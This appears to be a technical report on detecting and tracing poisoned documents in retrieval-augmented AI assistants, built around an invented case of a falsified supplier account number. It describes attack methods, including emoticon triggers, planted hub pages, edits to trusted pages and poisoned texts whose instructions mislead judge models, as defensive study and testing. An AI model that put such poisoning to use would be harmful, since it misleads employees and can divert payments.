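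Retrievers differ in how sensitive they are to wording. When Abdallah and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, ReasonIR's nDCG@10 fell from 24.1 to 18.7 on a 100-point scale, while GTE-Qwen2's rose from 23.3 to 24.5. The retrieved lists can change even when the average score is stable, because one relevant chunk can replace another without changing the score.

In an extreme case, a single rare symbol decides which texts are retrieved. In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added texts containing an emoticon (a face made of punctuation marks) to collections of up to millions of texts. Queries with the same emoticon retrieved these texts nearly 100% of the time, whatever the question was about, and queries without it never did. About 83% of the emoticons tested had this effect. Sentinel queries in plain prose would never retrieve such a text, so its count would be zero.

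Chunk boundaries mainly affect newness. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) reuses a stored embedding only if the chunk's text is exactly the same, so changing one character makes a chunk new. If the software cuts pages every 200 words, adding a sentence at the top of a 20-chunk page moves every boundary, and all 20 chunks count as changed. A hundred such edits would account for all 2,000 changed chunks in the invented assistant's week, although only 100 sentences were new.

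The company can reduce this by splitting pages at headings or paragraph breaks, or by comparing the old and new versions of the whole page. The comparison should show which sentences changed as well as how many, because changing one digit in an account number is a tiny edit.

### Approximate indexes, rerankers and new models

An approximate index is faster because it checks only some of the stored embeddings, so it sometimes misses a true nearest neighbour. Pathak and Sharma tested their admission gate with an index that found 93–96% of the true top ten. At that rate, 2,000–3,500 of the 50,000 chunks the invented assistant retrieves each day would be ones that an exact search wouldn't have returned.

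Few of the gate's decisions changed as a result:

| Documents | Decisions changed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural hubs | 58 of 1,000 | 5.8% |
| Random documents | 8 of 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Definitions and overviews | 5 of 1,500 | 0.3% |
| Wikipedia passages | 1 of 1,500 | 0.1% |
| Planted hubs | 0 of 64 | 0% |
| All | 72 of 6,064 | 1.2% |

The overall rate depends on the share of natural hubs, which change most often because many of them lie near the limit. They made up about a sixth of the test documents but only 1% of the corpus, so the rate for a normal week's documents would be closer to 0.4%. The planted hubs were far above the limit, but there were only 64 of them, so the true rate for such hubs could still be as high as 5%.

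Errors from approximate search mostly repeat from one run to the next. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) found that approximate search is not a main cause of changing results, contrary to common belief. If the index misses a chunk for some query today, it will probably miss it again tomorrow, so repeating the query won't reveal the mistake. To find these misses, operators can occasionally run an exact search on a sample of queries and compare the results.

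A reranker replaces the initial scores with its own, which may look more like probabilities. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, 2026) used two commercial services that return a probability of relevance for each document to rerank the top 50 results for 300 scientific claims. nDCG@10 rose from 0.64 to 0.75 with one service and 0.78 with the other. The researchers didn't check whether the probabilities were accurate, and one service gave many documents a score of exactly zero.

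Ties like these can create false hubs. Tatar and Şener broke them by document identifier, which makes their experiment repeatable. In a monitored system, the same rule would favour the same identifiers in every tie, giving those documents extra hits. An attacker who could choose a file name might exploit this. Breaking ties at random removes the advantage, but then two runs of the same query can return different results.

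Reranking had little measurable effect in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), possibly because the reranker's scores resembled those of the search. An operator can check whether a reranker changes the order of the chunks by logging each chunk's rank before and after reranking.

Switching to a new embedding model disturbs every signal at once. Tacheny checked which of two sentence pairs each model scored higher, and two models disagreed in 8–15% of cases. Chunks will therefore change rank throughout an index even if nobody has edited a document.

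Retrieval gets worse when the index is not refitted after a change of embedding model. *IVF-TQ* (2026) fitted a compressed index to passages embedded by one model and then added passages embedded by another. Without refitting, the index found 72% of the true top ten after a mild change of model and 52% after a drastic one. With refitting, it found 76% and 72%. Not refitting therefore lowered the share found by about 3 percentage points after the mild change and about 20 after the drastic one. Compression probably caused most of the remaining errors.

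The choice of embedding model also affects how well a correctly set up monitor works. Pathak and Sharma's gate caught every topic hub at the main test setting with four of five models, but only 58% with e5-large, the most crowded of the five. Its average cosine between topic averages and the overall average for queries was 0.961. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because the gate caught every hub with gte-large, which was almost as crowded at 0.952. An operator has to test the monitor with the model the company uses.

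### Sampling error

Even with perfect relevance scores, a document's hit count depends on which sentinel queries are in the set. If hits are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The count for a document that averages four hits will therefore vary by about two from one set of queries to another.

Four hits is also the level at which Pathak and Sharma's gate holds a document back. For a document whose expected number of hits is μ, the probability that it reaches four is

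$$P(X\ge4)=1-e^{-\mu}\left(1+\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{2}+\frac{\mu^3}{6}\right)$$

With the gate's 5,571 sentinel queries and the invented assistant's 5,000 daily questions, this gives:

| Expected sentinel hits | Appearances a day | Chance that the gate holds it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 57% |
| 8 | 7.2 | 96% |
| 16 | 14.4 | over 99.9% |

The gate is almost certain to catch a strong hub, but it is about as likely to miss a document near the limit as to catch it. Scoring the document again with the same queries gives the same result, so only new or additional queries help.

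Sentinel queries that resemble each other add less information than the same number of distinct queries. If they come in groups of five near-copies, a document gets its hits five at a time, and a count with an expected value of four hits has a standard deviation of about 4.5 instead of two.

Pathak and Sharma compared the gate's score with a full count of how often each document was retrieved. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the documents in the same order, was 0.77 when the sentinels covered about half of the available queries. It rose to 0.92 with 8,000 queries and to 0.98 with all of them. The 0.77 is probably less worrying than it looks, because most documents have no hits or only one, so much of the disagreement is about the order of documents nobody would investigate.

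Better coverage takes little computing time, since scoring a document took under half a millisecond even with every query in the test collection. But a company can't score documents against every future query, because it doesn't know in advance what its employees will ask.

The limit also has a sampling error, because it depends on only 50 documents, the highest-scoring 1% of 5,000 ordinary ones. The true rate of false alarms could easily be 0.9% or 1.1%. An average is easier to estimate than such a high percentile. Kim and colleagues base the limit in their GMTP filter on an average. They sampled 1,000 queries for each collection and found that using 10,000 changed the result by less than 1%.

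### How many alarms are real

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the 2,000 chunks that change each week in the invented assistant, it raises 20 false alarms a week, or 260 in a 13-week quarter. Chance alone will make the weekly number vary by four or five, so a week with 28 alarms is no sign of an attack.

Suppose that one of the quarter's 26,000 changed chunks is poisoned, and that the monitor has a 91% chance of catching it, the gate's average against crude text attacks. If π is the fraction of chunks that are poisoned, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of false alarms, the probability that an alarm is real is

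$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.91}{0.91+260}\approx\frac{1}{287}$$

About one alarm in 290 is real. Better recall hardly changes this. With a perfect recall of 100%, it would be one in 261, and with 79%, the gate's worst result over five runs, one in 330. The rate of false alarms matters much more:

| False alarms among harmless chunks | False alarms a quarter | Real alarms, at 91% recall |
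| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 260 | 1 in 287 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 1 in 30 |
| 0.01% | 2.6 | 1 in 4 |

At ten minutes each, the 20 alarms in the first row take a little over three hours a week to review, which may be worth it to protect payments. But a reviewer who has dismissed 200 harmless pages in a row may dismiss the poisoned one too.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but lets more poisoned documents go undetected. A limit of 0.003 would stop flagging nearly all the natural hubs in Pathak and Sharma's corpus, reducing false alarms to roughly 0.01% of documents. For the invented assistant, this limit equals 15 appearances a day. The poisoned travel page, with 180, would still be far above the limit, but a page that misled ten employees a day would probably go undetected.

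The estimate of one poisoned chunk a quarter is invented, and a company that has never found one can't know whether its own rate is higher or lower. If an attacker plants ten chunks in a quarter, one alarm in 30 is real even with a 1% false alarm rate.

### What the remedies cost

Using ranks instead of scores removes differences in scale between models and between questions. Near-ties can still swap places, though, and ranks don't show how large a chunk's lead is. Abdallah and colleagues saw this loss of information when they combined keyword search with embeddings. For weaker retrievers, merging the two lists by rank improved the results less than adding scaled scores did.

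Weighting each hit by its rank reduces the effect of near-ties. If a hit counts as 1/rank, a chunk that slips from tenth to eleventh place loses 0.1 of a hit instead of a whole one. But this weighting can cause the monitor to miss a poisoned chunk that usually ranks near the bottom of the list, even though that chunk may affect the model's answer as much as the first result does.

Per-query normalisation keeps the size of the lead but corrects for scale. It subtracts the average score for the query and divides by the standard deviation:

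$$z_i=\frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

If one poisoned chunk scores 0.90 and nine others score 0.70, the poisoned chunk gets a *z* of 3. If five poisoned chunks score 0.90 and five others score 0.70, each poisoned chunk gets a *z* of only 1, because together they raise both the average and the standard deviation. An attacker can therefore hide poisoned chunks by adding more of them. Calculating the average over the top 100 results makes this harder, but the software then has to fetch and log ten times as many results.

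Running each sentinel query in several wordings and averaging the scores reduces the noise from wording. With five independent wordings, the noise falls from 0.005 to 0.0022, and the probability of a swap in the earlier example falls from 29% to 10%. A full run would then take nearly 28,000 searches instead of 5,571, which is more than employees make in five days. Averaging can also hide an attack that depends on exact words. If a poisoned chunk ranks first for one wording and doesn't appear for the other four, its average score will look harmless. The monitor should therefore keep the highest score as well as the average.

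Longer windows reduce sampling error in counts of real questions, but they delay detection. In the invented assistant, an average chunk would be expected to appear nine times in 18 days, and one with twice the average rate 18 times. After 18 days, about 530 of 100,000 average chunks would have reached 18 appearances by chance. The poisoned travel page would reach 18 in less than three hours at a steady rate. It makes sense to run both a short window with a high limit to catch strong hubs and a long window to catch weaker ones. The long window may miss an attack that ends within a few days.

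Separate baselines for each index version prevent a new embedding model from setting off thousands of alarms. The operator can run the sentinel queries on the new index before the switch and recalculate every limit. Counts of real questions take longer to rebuild, because employees have to ask those questions again. For the first week or two, the monitor will be poor at detecting anything but strong hubs, and an attacker who knows the switch date can take advantage of this.

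If the index already contains poisoned documents, retrieving them will look normal against the new baseline. Reviewers should therefore compare the most retrieved documents before and after the switch and read any that are new to the list.

A company can also postpone the switch. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites Drift-Adapter, which converts the new model's queries to fit the old index and reportedly keeps 95–99% of the recall of full re-embedding. This gives the company time to prepare the baselines, although the paper mainly argues that a complete migration still has to re-embed every document eventually.

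Requiring two signals before raising an alarm reduces false alarms the most. If each signal wrongly flags 1% of chunks and the two are independent, both will flag 0.01%, or 2.6 chunks a quarter. If one signal has a recall of 91% and the other 80%, both will flag 73% of poisoned chunks, and about one alarm in five will be real. However, the chance of missing a poisoned chunk triples, from 9% with the stronger signal alone to 27%.

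Two signals are rarely truly independent, however. If 30% of the harmless chunks that set off the first signal also set off the second, 78 false alarms a quarter remain, and only one alarm in 108 is real. At the admission gate, newness adds no information beyond the count, because every document there is new. Breadth across subjects is calculated from the same lists as the count, so one odd set of queries can distort both. A department that uploads a folder produces many new chunks and many similar ones at once. Pairs of signals work better when they come from separate records, such as a high count from the search log and an unfamiliar editor from the wiki's history.

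The rule also misses attacks that can set off only one signal. A single false page about Norvik's account, written from a stolen but familiar login, has a low retrieval count, forms no group and comes from an ordinary source. The only signal is that the page is new. One signal should be enough to trigger a check on payment details, though two can be required for low-risk content such as the canteen menu.

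## Investigating an alarm and testing the monitor

At 09:14 on 4 March, an employee asks the invented assistant which account to pay for Norvik, and the reranker puts a chunk of memo 318 first. Somebody edited the memo at 17:40 the day before, and the new version, version 7, became searchable at 02:00. Because the question concerns a payment, a new top result is enough to raise an alarm. A reviewer asks the employee not to pay yet and checks whether the new text is false. Meanwhile, the assistant goes back to version 6.

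### From alarm to decision

The reviewer first saves version 7 and its log record, in case whoever edited the memo restores the old wording. She then compares the two versions. The editor changed the account number and added one sentence to say that Norvik closed its old account in February. Either an attacker or a careful colleague in finance might well have written that. The comparison has at least narrowed the investigation to the account number.

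Next, she asks the question again with version 7 of the memo, with version 6, and without the memo. She asks five times in each condition because a model's answers vary, and she runs a new search each time.

| Memo 318 | New account | Old account | No account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Removed | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows show that the edit changed the answer. But when she removes the memo, the assistant still gives the new account number four times out of five. Removing the memo freed places in the top ten, and a support ticket with the same number moved up into one of them. Removing one document may not change the answer if another can also produce it, so if she had tried only this removal, she might have wrongly concluded that the memo was harmless.

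She then looks for related edits by searching for the exact account number, and finds it in the memo, in the ticket and on another supplier's page. Two unrelated suppliers are unlikely to share a bank account. The login that edited the memo also edited the other supplier's page 12 minutes later. It belongs to a colleague who edits the finance wiki every week. She phones him, since a message might reach whoever has stolen his account, and he says he made neither edit.

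Finally, somebody in finance calls Norvik on a number the company already had, and Norvik confirms that its account hasn't changed. The earlier checks couldn't show this, because if Norvik had moved to a new bank, the edit would still have changed the answer, and the ticket might have been Norvik's own announcement. In that case, the reviewer would have released version 7 and recorded her approval.

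Instead, she quarantines the ticket and both edited versions by moving them to a place where investigators can read them but the search can't return them. She restores the approved pages, and the IT department blocks the login. The log shows that version 7 appeared for one query and the other supplier's page for three, so she needs to warn four employees.

Because only about three new payment chunks arrive each day, the company could make the phone call first. For most other subjects, no single call will settle the matter, so the reviewer can use the comparison and the repeated query to decide which edits deserve more time.

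### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, automated part of this work in a system called RAGForensics. It starts with a question and an answer that a user has reported as wrong:

1. The search returns the five best results for the question.
2. A language model reads each result separately and judges whether it would lead to the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
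3. The system removes the results that would, and searches again.
4. It stops when the model has cleared five results.

Because it searches again after each removal, this procedure could also have found the support ticket in the Norvik case.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three datasets, with five poisoned texts per question. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. After it removed the flagged texts, the attacker's answer disappeared on Natural Questions and MS MARCO but remained for 6–12% of the questions on HotpotQA.

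Removing the poison often didn't restore the right answer. The system answered only 52–56% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, 40–54% on HotpotQA and 80–84% on MS MARCO. The researchers raised this to 96–100% by adding a correct text for each question, with a marker labeling it as the latest information, and instructing the model to prefer marked texts. A company that copies this method should strip the marker from everything its users write, because an attacker who learned the marker could add it to a false page.

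Zhang and colleagues also suggest attributing an error to the model rather than to poisoning if the system gives the same wrong answer after the cleanup. This works only if the cleanup removed all the poisoned documents. In the Norvik case, a reviewer who removed only the memo would have got the same wrong answer and might have ruled out an attack.

RAGForensics often fails against attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, tested it against nine attacks, including four of this kind. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGForensics missed 54–87% of the poisoned texts in those four attacks, which still succeeded 56–93% of the time after the cleanup. The researchers attribute this to instructions in the poisoned texts, which also misled the model judging them.

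Their new system, RAGOrigin, looks beyond the first five results because some poisoned texts may rank just below them. It divides the ranked documents into groups of five and has the model answer the question from each group alone. It stops when half of the groups tested so far don't produce the wrong answer. If the first two groups produce it and the next two don't, for example, RAGOrigin examines 20 texts. It then gives each text *u* a responsibility score:

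$$RS(u)=\frac{\overline{ES}(u)+\overline{SC}(u)+\overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

*ES* is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question. *SC* measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and *GC* measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question. The bars mean each measure is standardised, as in a z-score. A clustering algorithm divides the texts into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

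Across nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean texts and missed at most 1% of poisoned ones. It took 1.3–2.2 seconds per case, compared with 1.3–1.4 seconds to answer a question. The reported cost of no more than $0.0004 per case covers only the calls to GPT-4o-mini. The researchers ran the experiments on a machine with eight data-centre graphics cards, which a company would also have to pay for.

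Dividing scores into two groups produces a higher-scoring group even if nobody has attacked the index. The clustering can identify suspicious documents after an attack, but it can't show that an attack took place. Both systems also require an answer known to be wrong, and the reviewer doesn't know whether the answer is wrong when an alarm goes off. If she gave RAGForensics a correct answer, it would flag the legitimate pages that support it. She could use either system after the phone call to Norvik, to look for other documents with the same false claim.

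### Tracing before anyone reports an error

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) proposes TRACE, a method that works without a reported error. It checks whether several retrieved documents strongly steer the model towards the same phrase.

For each document, TRACE calculates how much each token influences the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps the five most influential tokens. Phrases that recur in enough documents become candidates. In a second pass, TRACE replaces "Yes, the answer is:" with each candidate phrase and measures the influence again. It raises an alarm if words from the candidate are among the three most influential tokens in enough documents. These calculations need gradients from the model, so TRACE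 can't run on a commercial model available only through an online service.

With a balanced setting and five results per query, TRACE caught 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean lists, averaged over three small open models and three datasets. A more sensitive setting caught 95–100% of the attacks, compared with 85–99% for RAGForensics. It was also faster, taking 1.0–1.3 seconds per question instead of 5.4–9.1 with two of the models, and about 9 seconds instead of 17 with the third. The comparison covers only attacked questions, so it doesn't show which method raises fewer false alarms.

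The balanced setting performed much worse on longer lists:

| Results per query | Attacks caught | False alarms on clean lists | Time per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 88% | 13% | 3.8 seconds |
| 10 | 99% | 58% | 10.1 seconds |
| 20 | 99% | 85% | 50.0 seconds |

TRACE requires a phrase to recur in a fixed number of documents, which happens by chance more often among 20 results than among five. The invented assistant returns ten results, so it would have about 2,900 false alarms a day at this setting. Chen and colleagues advise adjusting the thresholds to the number of results and using TRACE only as a first screening step.

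TRACE is also poorly suited to attacks that use a single document. When one of the five results was poisoned, the balanced setting raised an alarm only 10% of the time, less often than on clean lists. Lower thresholds increased the rate to 68% but also make chance matches in clean lists more likely.

TRACE also raises false alarms when clean passages agree with each other. The researchers collected 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised an alarm in 39% of the runs. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with that for GuardRAG, which removed clean documents that agreed with each other.

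### Removing the copies

After the reviewer has restored the approved memo, the assistant may still retrieve the false account number from a copy. Eric (2026) demonstrates this with an invented refund policy in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge base contamination"), a blog post on the Taiwanese technology site iThome. The approved version allowed refunds for 30 days, and an unreviewed edit changed this to 180. Eric then revoked the edit in the record of sources but didn't rebuild the searchable copy, and all five test queries still retrieved the 180-day version. After a rebuild, they retrieved the 30-day version again.

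The test shows how the failure happens, but not how often it happens in real systems. The search method was deterministic and returned only one result, so the five queries were bound to retrieve the same text.

In the Norvik case, the false number could survive in several places:

| Copy | How the false number could return | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chunks in the index | The search uses them until the next rebuild | Delete every chunk of version 7 now |
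| Cached search results and answers | The software reuses a stored answer for the same question | Clear entries that drew on version 7 |
| Summaries | A weekly digest of supplier changes repeats the number | Rewrite the digest from approved pages |
| Agent memory | The agent saved the account number during task 5512 | Delete the note and anything derived from it |
| Replicas and backups | A restored backup brings version 7 back | Keep a list of revoked versions and check it after every restore |

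Waiting for the next scheduled rebuild can leave a poisoned document in search results for hours. The poisoned travel page appears for 180 queries a day, so if a reviewer finds it at 10:00 and the index isn't rebuilt until 02:00, it will appear for about 120 more.

Searching for the account number will find exact copies, but not a summary that only mentions Norvik's "new bank". To find such a summary, the reviewer needs a record of which documents each summary and memory came from. If the company hasn't kept that record, she can delete or rebuild everything the assistant wrote about Norvik after 02:00 on 4 March.

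Eric recommends running fixed queries to confirm that the old version no longer appears, and checking that caches and replicas are up to date. The reviewer should ask the original question in several wordings and repeat the test after the next rebuild. She should look at the retrieved chunks as well as the answers, because the false text may still be among the results even when the answer is correct, and may affect the next answer. She should also check emails and payment orders that employees or agents have already prepared, since cleaning the index won't change those.

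### Official advice on logs and sources

OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists ten major risks for applications that use language models. One entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, warns that poisoned data can come from insiders, prompts, initial data loading or unverified providers, and recommends access rules that keep different user groups' data apart. *LLM08 Vector Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), a guide by the security company FireTail, also advises companies to accept data only from trusted sources, audit those sources regularly and keep detailed logs. SC Media likewise recommends logging every retrieval to spot suspicious activity early.

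This is sensible advice, but a detailed log can still omit the document version or the edit time, and the Norvik investigation would have stalled without them. OWASP cites three references on deliberate poisoning, but evidence that attackers can poison an index doesn't show how often a log would reveal the poisoning.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list also includes vector and embedding weaknesses. According to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the entry fell from eighth place to ninth, with its scope unchanged. OWASP still ranks the risks mainly by a community vote, but this time it compared the result with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Such data can show which problems people report, but not how well a particular defence works.

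The 2026 list has a separate entry for data and model poisoning, which Eric describes as covering the whole life cycle of the data, including how a system takes in, transforms and stores it. A company that wants advice on poisoned documents should therefore read both entries. It also has to test its own monitor to find out how many poisoned documents the monitor would catch.

### Planting harmless documents

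The company can copy its index, add harmless false documents to the copy, and replay a week of logged queries and edits in their original order. For the invented assistant, that means 35,000 queries and 2,000 new or edited chunks. Employees never see the answers, and the test should have its own caches and agent memory so that it doesn't affect the real system.

Most of the planted documents can concern something trivial, such as the colour of visitor badges. To test the rules for payments, the company can invent a supplier and give it an account number that no bank could have issued. The test should include each type of attack:

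| Attack | Planted document | Signal to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several texts for one question | Five notes that give the wrong badge colour | Group of similar results, several new chunks |
| One text for one question | A note that the invented supplier's old account is out of date | New chunk on a payment question |
| Topic hub | A page that appears for most travel questions | Retrieval count |
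| Universal hub | A general page that appears for questions of every kind | Retrieval count and breadth |
| Edit to a trusted page | One changed digit in a familiar supplier record | Changed answer |
| New source | A note on a newly connected drive | First-seen alarm |
| Poisoned memory | A saved note with the wrong badge colour | Record of the memory's origin |

The testers should record the planted documents' identifiers in a separate list that the monitor can't read. Marking the documents with a special word in their text would change their embeddings, and the monitor might detect that word instead of the attack.

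Someone who knows how the monitor works should write some of the planted documents. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics this way by adding to poisoned texts either the correct answer or a claim that the text would lead to the correct answer. The system still classified 96–100% of texts correctly. The attacks that later defeated it weren't designed to evade it, so a test also needs a variety of attacks.

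The test also needs harmless cases that resemble attacks, such as a new travel policy, three old versions of the leave policy and the month-end rush of payment questions. TRACE's false alarm rate rose from 13% on ordinary clean lists to 39% on clean lists with strong agreement, so a test with only ordinary lists would have understated it.

### What to measure

The company should calculate recall separately for each type of attack, because overall recall depends on how many attacks of each type are in the test. A monitor that catches all 20 planted hubs and none of 20 single documents has an overall recall of 50%, although its recall is 100% for hubs and 0% for single documents. Even 20 catches out of 20 leave some doubt. If the true recall were 86%, the monitor would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Ruling out a recall below 95% with the same confidence would take 59 catches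 out of 59.

Before calculating recall, the testers should confirm that the search returned each planted document at least once. A document that the search never returned tested only the checks on new text, not the checks on retrieval.

The company can count false alarms by replaying several weeks of queries without the planted documents. Reviewers should still read a sample of these alarms, since the copied index may contain genuinely poisoned documents.

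Time to detection should run from the indexing time until the search can no longer return the document. An alarm that waits two days for a reviewer protects nobody during those two days. Multiplying this time by the number of appearances per day gives the number of queries exposed. In this invented result, the attack that the company stops sooner reaches more employees:

| | Travel page | Payment memo |
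| --- | --- | --- |
| Appearances a day | 180 | 1 |
| Time until removal | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Queries exposed | 30 | 3 |

The company should also record the topic of each query, because the three about payments could cost it more than the 30 about travel.

Documents that the monitor never catches have no time to detection, but the queries they reach still belong in the count of exposed queries. Suppose the testers plant ten documents that each reach one query a day. The reviewers remove eight after one day and miss the other two for the whole week. The average time to detection is only one day because it includes only the eight that were caught. But the ten documents reached 22 queries, and the two missed documents account for 14 of them.

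The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the embedding model, the chunk size or the number of results. After changing the embedding model, it should test with both the old planted texts and new ones written for the new model. An old text may stop causing alarms because it no longer matches the question under the new model, even if the monitor works as well as before. The new texts show whether the monitor can still catch an attacker who has adapted to the change.
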